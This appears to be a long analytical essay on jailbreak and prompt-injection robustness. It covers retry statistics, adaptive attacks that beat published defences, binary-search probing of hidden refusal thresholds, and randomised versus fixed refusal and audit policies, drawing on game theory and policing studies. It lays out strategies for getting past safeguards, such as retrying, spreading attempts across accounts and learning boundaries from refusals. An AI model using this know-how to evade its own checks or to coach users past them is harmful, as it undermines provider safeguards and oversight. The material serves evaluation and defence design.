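Some of the best published figures on repeated attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same as for jailbreaking, though the two problems are different. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The table compares the results for more attempts with two simple calculations.

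| Attempts | Measured | If every target gave way 4.7% of the time | If 63% of targets gave way 7.5% of the time and the rest never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The mixture fits well, but other mixtures would too. In particular, 100 attempts aren't enough to distinguish a target that never gives way from one that gives way once in 10,000 attempts.

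The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the later Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the first 25 would almost certainly have succeeded.

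### How much chance real refusals contain

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely next word. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. The study sent four small open-weight models 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, without adding any jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

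A request "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label:

| Model | Flips over 5 runs at temperature 0 | Flips over 5 runs at temperature 1 | Flips over all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The flips at temperature 0 are surprising, because those five runs should have been identical. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware probably explain some of them, since they can change a word and then everything after it. Others came from the judge labeling identical replies differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of these, so at least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge. Llama gave five identical replies to 643 requests, and the judge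 gave mixed labels to only one of them.

Many flips are also less serious than they sound, because the reply only changed from a refusal to a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The models complied least often at temperature 1, where replies are more random, perhaps because those replies made less sense.

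The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. For Llama, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A provider with a 5% overall failure rate may thus have some requests that fail half the time and many that hardly ever fail.

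Larsen also estimated how many attempts a user would need to get compliance. The median was two, but it describes the easiest requests, because it covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request in which the model complied at least once in 20 runs. A combination with a true 1% chance of compliance on each attempt would have had an 82% chance of producing no compliance in those runs and being left out of the calculation.

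Larger models have had less systematic testing of this kind. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes to requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused. The changes reversed more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of text, such as ransom notes to accompany malware, but none for working malware. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over long tasks, measured how often models that had refused gave way under continued pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol at most 10%, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The newest models in these tests are not uniformly better, and a model that often refuses at first may still give way later.

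### How success grows with the number of attempts

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden goals that an attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts, according to a stated judge. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues reported that this rate seemed to follow a power law as an attacker submitted more randomly altered copies of a request. Biroli argues in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) that the rate doesn't follow a power law.

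Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests and found that the share of requests for which every attempt had failed shrank faster as attempts increased. The power-law exponent for this decline kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. At an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the remaining requests unbroken, and at 2 they would leave only 1%. If the exponent were constant, every tenfold increase in attempts would shrink the share by the same factor, and providers could test a model with 100 attempts per request and extrapolate to 10,000.

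The reason lies in how p varies between requests. After n attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a p below about 1/n, so the curve depends on how common very small values of p are. An earlier model by Feng and colleagues used a beta distribution for p, in which the share of requests with p below 1/n falls as a power of n, so the curve follows a power law. Biroli found instead that the logarithm of p had a roughly bell-shaped distribution across requests. Requests with a very small p are then rarer, and the share that has not yet succeeded falls faster and faster.

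Biroli fitted both statistical models to the results of up to 100 attempts and used them to predict the results of up to 10,000. On two small Qwen language models, the predictions from Biroli's own model for the share with no successful attempt were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta model.

Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually turns exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest of the 400 requests is left, the curve follows the retry formula for that request. A larger test set would delay the change.

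This is good evidence against extrapolating in a straight line, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots. All the language models tested were small, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which outside users can't do, although a check with ordinary text gave a similar pattern. The mathematical model doesn't apply to attackers who use each reply to choose their next attempt.

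### When the judge's mistakes add up too

Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers use software to decide which attempts succeeded. The software's mistakes accumulate by the same formula. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, 63% of requests will appear to have succeeded after 100 replies each, even if none has.

Biroli's main judge had a much worse problem. It marked 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while a stricter judge marked 0.3%. In a blind review of 500 replies from one model, a human agreed with 14% of the main judge's unsafe labels and 79% of the stricter judge's. The curve kept its general form under the stricter labels, so the argument about power laws still holds, but the estimates of how easily each model can be made to give an unsafe reply do not.

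Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show the same difficulty in a simpler experiment. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and had it answer each one 100 times without any change of wording. A request counted as a success if the judging procedure accepted at least one answer:

| How the replies were judged | Requests that succeeded |
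|---|---|
| A search for typical refusal phrases | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3, scoring how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |
| Informal review by hand | about 42% |

The phrase search counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply is nonsense. In another part of the study, attacks in rarely spoken languages had a 96% success rate by this method but 2.7% when scored by Qwen3. Many of the replies that the phrase search counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

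Even on the lowest estimate, repetition made a large difference, because none of the three automated methods had found any successes with one answer per request. But a success rate of 50% after 100 attempts doesn't determine p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. p might be 0.7% for every request, or it might be high for half of the requests and zero for the rest. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to publish the success rate at several numbers of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

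Comparisons between attacks are just as fragile. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 32 percentage points on one model, but trailed it by 50 after they changed how many answers each attack could collect and how one of them searched. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) argues more generally that research on repeated prompting is mostly descriptive and can't predict how many failures to expect in sustained use.

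### Finding a hidden threshold by asking

The attackers described so far learn nothing from a refusal except to try again. An attacker who notices which requests fail can do far better.

Suppose a shop gives refunds without a receipt up to some secret limit between £0 and £1,000. A customer asks about £500. If the shop agrees, the limit is at least £500, and the customer asks about £750 next. If it refuses, they try £250. Every reply halves the range, so after ten questions the customer knows the limit to within a pound. Asking about £1, £2, £3 and so on could take a thousand questions.

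Suppose the provider answers any request whose value is below a fixed threshold b between 0 and 1. After k well-chosen questions, the range that must contain b has a width of 1/2ᵏ. To find b to within e, a user therefore needs about log₂(1/e) questions, which is about 10 for a precision of one in a thousand and 20 for one in a million.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) applies this idea to spam filters that score a message by adding up its weighted features. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and wants to change a message as little as possible. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can estimate each one's weight with a binary search, so the number of queries per feature grows only with log(1/e). The attacker then changes the feature that affects the score most relative to the size of the change.

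Rules based on yes/no features can be harder to learn. For some, there is no known efficient way even to find out which features matter. Yet if all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, Lowd and Meek's method still finds a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested it on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with more than 250,000 features, and judged the number of queries reasonable. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to filters that nobody can efficiently reconstruct, since an attacker only needs to find a message that gets through with little change, not map the whole rule.

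Some rules defeat this approach. If a filter lets through only two exact combinations of features, and the attacker knows the less useful one, finding the other takes luck or a search through every combination. With 30 yes/no features, there are more than a billion combinations. But an email filter or chatbot that rejected nearly everything would be useless.

A chatbot's policy fits some of these assumptions. It stays the same between updates, and a user can send it almost any text. But nobody has a list of the features the policy depends on, and a request has no single value that a user can raise or lower. Ten questions is a lower limit for an ideal case, not an estimate for a real chatbot.

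Accidental randomness in refusals slows a user's search for the policy's threshold but doesn't prevent it. If each reply is misleading 10% of the time, a user who asks ten questions once each will get ten accurate replies only 35% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 92%, but requires 50 questions in total. Near the threshold, replies may become so erratic that the user can't locate it any more precisely, but they hardly need to by then, because a request that succeeds half the time will probably succeed within a few retries.

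### What the wording of a refusal adds

A bare refusal can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, while an explanation can rule out more. Suppose a message contains eight details and the policy forbids one of them. A user who gets only bare refusals could find it in three more attempts by removing half of the details still in question each time. If the chatbot names the detail when it refuses, the user needs no further attempts to find it. The woman with the filing cabinet benefited from a hint of this kind.

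*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses a case in which the reply reveals how close a request is to the boundary. A fraud filter can accept a transaction, reject it or reply "review needed", but it may give the third reply to at most 30% of ordinary transactions. If it reserves that reply for the transactions nearest the threshold, a fraudster who knows the threshold can't get a transaction accepted by keeping it just below, but one who doesn't know it learns from every "review needed" that the threshold is nearby.

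With a single threshold, this extra information barely helps, because repeatedly halving the range already finds the threshold efficiently. It matters more for complicated rules, where a yes or no may reveal little about where the boundary is. In the worst case, the number of queries needed for a precision of e grows with 1/e when the filter withholds replies at random, but only with log(1/e) when withheld replies indicate where the boundary is. For a precision of one in a thousand, that means roughly 1,000 queries versus 10 for each dimension of the rule, ignoring constant factors. For other rules and kinds of data, there is no such difference.

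Gaikwad also tested simple classifiers on seven tasks involving census data, images and text. When each reply included the nearest case that would have received the opposite decision, an attacker could copy the classifier with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used only yes/no replies.

A chatbot gives a similar hint when it refuses a request but describes a version it would answer. A partial answer can also hint that a request is near the refusal threshold, since that is where partial answers are most useful. The hint is vaguer if the provider gives partial answers to a wide range of requests, because the user learns only that the threshold is somewhere in that range.

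Providers still have a good reason to explain refusals. Zheng and colleagues found that explained refusals are less frustrating, and honest users whose requests the chatbot has misunderstood need to know what to correct. Refusals without explanations make everyone try more times, which is a greater burden on a person typing each request than on someone using a program to send them.

### Attacks adapted to a particular defence

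The ideal searches above assume a simple rule, but adaptation has also worked against real defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences included adding instructions to the model, training it on known attacks, filtering its inputs or outputs and, in two cases, using a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that revised each attempt based on previous results, and their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

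They compared these attacks with a fixed attack from a public benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows the success rates for two models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
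| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. A developer who tested PromptGuard with only that attack would have seen no successful attacks, although the filter made no difference to the adaptive attack.

The adaptive attack was limited to 800 attempts per goal. When it succeeded against these two models, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The attackers had some advantages over an ordinary chatbot user, such as access to the filters' confidence scores, which makes a boundary easier to find.

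Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 prompt injection challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the AI system's reasoning and actions, and between them they beat all 40 challenges. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated attack was also run on. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

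Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. A defence could still be completely defeated at these rates because so many people were trying, and it fails as soon as one of them finds an attack the others can copy.

Nasr and colleagues set aside the attacker's effort and risk because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, but both matter in a game. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 46, which might deter someone who has to write each attempt by hand or risks losing an account. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%, which affects every honest user.

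Testing a chatbot against a fixed list of attacks measures how its policy handles users who don't adapt to it. This is useful because many users try copied techniques, and blocking known techniques stops them. But the test gives little information about how the policy handles users who invent new ones. It also becomes less informative with use, because developers can train a model to refuse the listed attacks without making it more robust to others.

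A long series of failed attempts by real people is better evidence, but it has a similar limit. Willison (2026) describes a public prompt-injection challenge where 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a success probability p of 0.05% or more would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. The calculation can't rule this out, because that person's p could be much higher.

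## Fixed, hidden and randomised refusal rules compared

Probing helps a user only if the policy treats the next request the way it treated the last one. A provider could therefore make its policy harder to predict, in one of four ways. With fresh randomisation, it makes a new random draw for every request, so a refused message may succeed when the user resends it. With persistent randomisation, it makes one draw per user and keeps it for, say, a month, so resending the message changes nothing. It could also keep a fixed rule secret. Or it could answer as usual, check a random sample of conversations afterwards, and penalise the users it catches.

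### Twenty tries at the same request

Suppose a policy lets a certain forbidden request through 10% of the time, and a user sends it 20 times.

| Policy | Chance of an answer on the first try | Chance of at least one answer in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 0% |
| Fresh randomisation | 10% | 88% |
| Persistent randomisation, one account | 10% | 10% |
| Persistent randomisation, tries spread over five accounts | 10% | 41% |

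The retry formula gives 88% for 20 draws and 41% for five. Someone with 20 accounts would again have an 88% chance of success, so persistent randomisation is only as effective as the provider's ability to link a user's accounts. A hidden fixed rule that refuses this wording gives 0%, like any other fixed refusal, though the user may find another wording that succeeds.

Fresh randomisation also tends to favour users with harmful aims over legitimate ones. It makes sense for a user to try again if the chance of success times the value of the answer exceeds the effort of trying. In the earlier security example, moving from the restricted model to the full one was worth 50 to an attacker and 6 to a defender. If each try takes effort worth 1, a 10% chance of success is worth 5 to the attacker and 0.6 to the defender, so the attacker keeps trying while the defender doesn't start.

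With random checks after the fact, repeated tries also raise the user's chance of being reviewed. If the provider reviews 10% of conversations and the user makes each of the 20 tries in a new one, there is an 88% chance that it reviews at least one of them.

### Why a random rule can beat a fixed one

Research on strategic classification still provides a serious argument for randomising decisions. It studies automated decisions about people, typically applicants for loans or university places, who change what they submit because they know how the system decides. The decision-maker commits to a rule and applicants then adapt to it, as in the leader-follower game.

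*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a simple example, recast here as a lending decision. Half the applicants are suitable and score 2, and the other half are unsuitable and score 1. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and an unsuitable applicant can raise their score to 2 at a cost of 0.5. If the lender approves only people who score 2, all the unsuitable applicants raise their scores and get the loan. Approving or rejecting everybody is no better, so any fixed rule is right about only half the applicants.

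Now suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1. Raising a score from 1 to 2 increases the chance of approval from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, the same as the cost of raising the score, so unsuitable applicants have no reason to do it. The lender makes the right decision about all the suitable applicants and half the unsuitable ones, an accuracy of 75%.

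A chatbot provider would not want to give dangerous help to half of its malicious users. It could reach the same 75% by refusing everyone who scores 1 and accepting half of those who score 2, so all its mistakes would be wrongful refusals. The nurse example used this design, and the provider answered 49% of messages that contained a professional description of the case.

Randomising can even separate people who could imitate each other for free. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, equal numbers of applicants score 1, 2 and 3, and only those who score 1 are unsuitable. They can present themselves as 2s at no cost, but reaching a 3 costs anyone 0.9. The best fixed rule is right two thirds of the time. If the lender instead accepts every 3, no 2s and a random 10% of the 1s, the suitable applicants who score 2 pay to become 3s. The unsuitable applicants remain 1s, because a free 10%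 chance of approval is as good to them as certain approval at a cost of 0.9. Accuracy rises to about 97%, but a third of the applicants must spend 0.9 to show that they are suitable.

### The general result, and where the gain comes from

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2026) extends the argument to any kind of classifier. The decision-maker publishes a mixture, which is a set of classifiers with a probability for each, and draws one at random for every decision. Applicants know the mixture but not which classifier they will face. The best mixture is never worse than the best fixed classifier, because using one classifier with probability 1 is also a mixture.

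Their first theorem gives the condition for an even mixture of two classifiers, f and f′, to be strictly better. Let R(f) be the share of wrong decisions after people have adapted to f, let R(Q) be the same for the mixture, and let R* be the lowest error that any fixed classifier achieves. The saving from mixing is:

Λ = R(f) + R(f′) − 2R(Q)

Each classifier may also be somewhat worse than the best one, by E(f) = R(f) − R*. The mixture beats every fixed classifier if and only if:

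Λ > E(f) + E(f′)

Mixing improves accuracy only if it avoids more errors than the learner adds by using classifiers that aren't individually the best. The improvement is half the difference between these two amounts. On a set of credit-card transactions, the reduction in error from mixing, Λ, was 0.33 and the two excess errors added up to 0.07, so the mixture was more accurate by 0.13.

The saving comes from three changes in behaviour, which Geary and Gouk call dilution, deterrence and settling. In the table, approval is worth 10 to an applicant, so a 50% chance of it is worth 5. Satisfying both classifiers from scratch costs 15, so it is never worthwhile.

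| Mechanism | The applicant's position | Response to a single classifier | Response to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Fails both, and can satisfy either one for 3 | Pays 3 and gets approval | Pays 3 for an even chance |
| Deterrence | Fails both, and can satisfy either one for 7 | Pays 7 and gets approval | Does nothing, since an even chance is worth only 5 |
| Settling | Passes one, and can satisfy the other as well for 7 | Pays 7 if facing the one they fail | Keeps the even chance they already have |

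Mixing classifiers also discourages suitable applicants whom a classifier wrongly rejects, and in their case this is a loss. Mixing therefore helps only if most of the people it discourages are unsuitable. The best pair is two accurate classifiers that people would have to fool in different ways.

Geary and Gouk tested mixtures that chose between two decision trees with equal probability. They used public data on card fraud, credit scoring and house prices, with simulated applicants who always made the best response. The mixtures were more accurate than the best fixed tree by up to 0.13 for card fraud, 0.08 for credit scoring and 0.15 for house prices. These gains were measured on a single split of the data, with adapting set at the difficulty that most favoured the mixtures. The mixtures had no advantage when adapting was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody did. At one difficulty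 level in the credit-scoring data, the mixture was slightly worse than the fixed tree. Adding more trees helped little.

### How long a hidden rule stays hidden

The same experiments compared randomising with hiding. The simulated applicants knew the candidate trees but not which one the learner was using. They received decisions one after another and told each other the results, with 5% of the reports wrong. At first, hiding a fixed tree worked as well as the published mixture or better, and much better on the credit-scoring and house-price data. But on the card-fraud data, applicants had identified the tree well enough within 100 reports to push its accuracy below the mixture's.

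The mixture stayed accurate because an applicant who has worked out that the learner uses two trees equally often still doesn't know which one will decide the next case. Hiding the mixture as well helped only temporarily. On the other two datasets, the hidden mixtures' final accuracy was within 0.05 of the published mixture's and above the best fixed tree's.

A chatbot provider can infer little about its own policy from the figure of 100 reports, because the applicants were picking a tree from a known list and nobody has a list of the policies a chatbot might be following. But a popular chatbot's users can collect far more than 100 observations, and the attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were already sharing results on Reddit and Discord. A hidden boundary probably lasts much longer against one person working alone than against forum members who share results.

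A provider can slow this learning by hiding the outcome as well as the rule, as the safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5 would have done. But then honest users can't tell a weakened answer from a normal one, and may act on the weakened one.

### What free retries do to the result

In both models, each applicant gets one decision. Geary and Gouk's learner draws a new classifier every time, so if applicants could reapply for free, each new application would get a new random draw.

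All three mechanisms stop working when applicants can retry for free. An applicant who satisfies one of the two classifiers has a 97% chance of approval within five tries, so mixing no longer dilutes that chance. The applicant whom the mixture deterred will now pay the 7, because near-certain approval is worth almost 10. The applicant who settled for an even chance is now approved without paying anything. With unlimited free retries, a mixture eventually accepts everything that any of its classifiers would accept, so it is at least as easy to get past as the weakest of them.

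Braverman and Garg's lender loses its advantage in the same way. When it approves half of the people who score 1, each free retry halves its gain over a fixed rule, so accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5% and then to about 56%. The more cautious version, which approves half of those who score 2, fails after one retry because two tries give a 75% chance of approval, which is worth more than the 0.5 it costs to raise a score. All the unsuitable applicants therefore raise their scores, and accuracy drops to 50%. In the example with three scores, 20 free tries raise the 10% chance of approval to 88%. The suitable applicants who score 2 also prefer applying as 1s to paying 0.9, and accuracy returns to two thirds, the same as under the best fixed rule.

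The provider could lower the odds of approval to allow for retries, but no single probability suits users who try very different numbers of times. If everybody tried exactly 20 times, approving 3.4% of tries would give each person the intended 50% chance. But an honest user who asks once would have a 3.4% chance, and an attacker with a program that asks 100 times would have a 97% chance.

Guarantees about averages have a similar weakness. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, notes that an earlier safety guarantee for this sort of training holds only in expectation, so some replies can be unsafe as long as others make up for them. A user who asks 20 times can keep the most harmful reply.

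Persistent randomisation prevents all this as long as the user has only one account, but it lets the user find out which rule they were assigned. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) argues that if an attacker learns the outcome of the draw before acting, the defender's expected result is an average of its results under each fixed rule, which can't be higher than the best of them. So against a user with time to probe, a persistent draw is no better than the best fixed rule.

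Randomisation could still make copied techniques less reliable. If a technique gets past one of four versions of a policy, and the provider assigns users to versions at random, only a quarter of the people who copy the technique will succeed on their first account. This would affect many users, since most of the jailbreak prompts in the WildChat story requests seem to have been ready-made. It would do much less against someone who invents techniques and can test each one. The provider would also have to maintain four policies of roughly equal quality.

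### Keeping a promise to randomise

Even with one decision per person, the lender in Braverman and Garg's first example has a reason to break its promise. Once no unsuitable applicant raises their score, the score shows exactly who is suitable, and the lender could be right every time by rejecting everyone who scores 1. But if applicants expect this, they will raise their scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one gives the decision-maker the same reason to break its promise, provided that applicants' suitability rises with a single score and some fairly mild assumptions about costs hold. The gain in accuracy therefore exists only if the decision-maker is committed to the random rule.

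Geary and Gouk suggest that outsiders might need to audit the random draws or verify them publicly. A chatbot provider would find it hard to commit to this. Its staff read logs and update its classifiers, sometimes within weeks, but they would have to leave a rule in place even when they could see it was wrong in particular cases. After a harmful answer, the company would have to explain that its policy had deliberately left the decision to chance.

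Braverman and Garg propose that the decision-maker instead commit to receiving less precise information. A lender that sees only a noisy score can't be tempted to use the exact one. In one of their examples, a fixed rule with noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule with exact scores. For a chatbot, though, noise that changes with every message again amounts to fresh randomisation, and a user can average it out by asking repeatedly.

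Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, identify a different weakness, which remains even if the leader keeps its promise. Under the lender's random rule, an unsuitable applicant does equally well by raising their score or leaving it alone. If all unsuitable applicants raise their scores, accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Bulinski and colleagues prove that, for almost all possible payoffs, the leader's best commitment either involves no randomness or leaves the follower with another response that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader.

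The leader can usually protect itself by giving up a little, as the provider did in the nurse example by answering 49% of messages instead of 50%. But the margin has to be wide enough for users who misjudge their chances, and a wider margin means refusing more nurses. This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but it does arise with refusals because the provider and an honest user both gain from a good answer.

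### When to announce checks and when to keep them secret

Random checks have a better record in law enforcement, where the people caught pay a penalty. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether police should announce where they are. Suppose speeding is worth 20 per mile to a driver on a 100-mile road, the fine is 100, and each officer can watch one mile. With ten officers in secret positions, the expected fine is 10 per mile, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce the positions, drivers at least slow down on those ten miles. With 30 officers, secrecy is better because the expected fine is 30 per mile and nobody speeds, whereas an announcement would prevent speeding on only 30 miles.

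In general, with G officers, Z miles, a fine of K and a gain from speeding of V, announcing is better when:

KG/Z < V < K

If a provider's staff can review only 5% of flagged conversations, choosing them at random deters a user only if the penalty (K) is more than 20 times what the user gains from misuse (V). Otherwise the provider would do better to announce that it reviews every flagged conversation on the most dangerous topic. If K is less than V, neither approach deters misuse.

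Lazear notes that a tax office may prefer secret audits even when they deter nobody, because it collects penalties from the people it catches. A chatbot provider collects no penalties, although it may learn something about how users get around its policy.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows why it can make sense to concentrate checks on an arbitrary group. Suppose that 50 people in a population of 100 would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. Half of each group has brown eyes and half has blue. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If the police instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and no one else, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes do. The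 optimal plan usually needs no more than two groups, and for some populations it is best to check everyone with equal probability.

A crackdown on one group works only if people know which group they are in and can't move to the other. If the provider chose half of all accounts at random and notified them in advance, the crackdown would fail against anyone who could open another account. A month in which the provider reviewed every conversation about explosives would be harder to avoid, since someone who wants to build a bomb gains nothing by asking about locks instead, but they could wait for the month to end.

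Eeckhout and colleagues applied their model to motorways in Belgium, where police announced which sections would have radar controls. Their data covered 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement would roughly equal its cost.

### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of moving checks against fixed ones, a randomised trial with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations held drink-driving checkpoints only at the location they considered best, some rotated them at random among their three best locations, and some held none. The trial covered 40 stations in its first phase in 2010 and 183 in its second in 2011.

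According to the paper's abstract, rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. In the results section, however, those figures are averages over all the stations that held checkpoints. At stations with rotating checkpoints alone, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the result for deaths is statistically weaker. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was significant for accidents but not for deaths.

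Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often the police ran these checkpoints, the fewer drunk drivers they caught per night, but accidents didn't fall significantly. This suggests that drivers were taking other roads. More frequent rotating checkpoints did not reduce the number caught per night. Accidents in those areas also stayed lower for 90 days after the campaign, presumably because drivers couldn't be sure it had ended.

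Banerjee and colleagues then estimated the best campaign using a model of how drivers learn. For drivers who had never seen such checks, it would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were watching every road. For drivers who already had accurate expectations, it would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road. An earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) put these campaigns at 82 and 21 days, with 75% of checkpoints on the popular road in the shorter one, so the exact numbers depend on modelling choices. In simulations, announcing the campaign in advance had a moderate effect on drivers with the beliefs they held at the time, but stopped drink-driving completely among drivers with accurate expectations.

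### Why this supports audits more than random refusals

A drunk driver risks a fine and the temporary loss of the vehicle on every trip, so the chance of being caught at least once grows with each trip. A chatbot user who is refused loses a few seconds and can try again. Randomly changing which requests the chatbot refuses is like moving a checkpoint where the police only ask drunk drivers to turn round and come back later. The Rajasthan results therefore support random reviews of conversations, with a penalty for misuse, much more than they support random refusals.

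Even for reviews, some conditions are less favourable than for roadside checkpoints. If drivers were warning each other, arrests would be expected to fall particularly sharply in the three days after a checkpoint, but Banerjee and colleagues found no such fall. Chatbot users who share techniques online probably learn faster than drivers. A review also happens after the user has received the answer, when it is too late to take it back.

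Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using this kind of model to oversee AI in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They draw on security games, in which a defender with too few guards commits to a random schedule and an attacker who has studied the schedule picks one target. Los Angeles International Airport and the US air marshals have used such schedules. Kim and colleagues suggest randomly auditing the human feedback used to train models. They also suggest randomly assigning scarce reviewers to areas such as medicine and coding, favouring areas where a failure could do more harm. Where they are unsure how much an attacker knows, they would assume that the attacker knows the schedule, since a plan that works against such an attacker should also work against a less informed one.

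Their proposal includes no experiments, and they acknowledge that the payoffs would be hard to estimate. The model is well suited to deciding how to allocate checking effort, which is what they propose using it for. But it assumes an attacker who picks one target and gets one chance, which is a poor description of someone sending messages to a chatbot.

### Random changes to the prompt

Researchers have also used randomness inside the defence. *SmoothLLM* (2023) adapted a method for making image classifiers more robust. The defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all the copies and follows the majority. The idea was that some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of odd characters, so a few random changes would break them.

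Taking a majority vote over ten copies of each request removes most of the randomness that a user could exploit by retrying. If each copy has a 10% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least six do so is about 0.015%. After 20 tries, the user's chance of success is still only 0.3%. This is close to a fixed rule, but the provider has to run the model ten times for each request.

But voting helps only if the random changes disrupt the attack. If a jailbreak works because of what it means, a few wrong letters make little difference, and most copies will get the same response as the original. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the random characters with paraphrases and summaries, partly for this reason and partly because garbled text makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan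 and Mehrotra, 2025) showed that SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes an attack always fails once enough characters have changed, which rarely holds in practice. The paper offered a weaker, probabilistic guarantee.

Later results have been poor. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested these defences on six open-weight models with 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly fluent text from public sources. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with paraphrasing. The best randomised method, which hides some words and has the model fill them in, reduced the rate to 10.7%.

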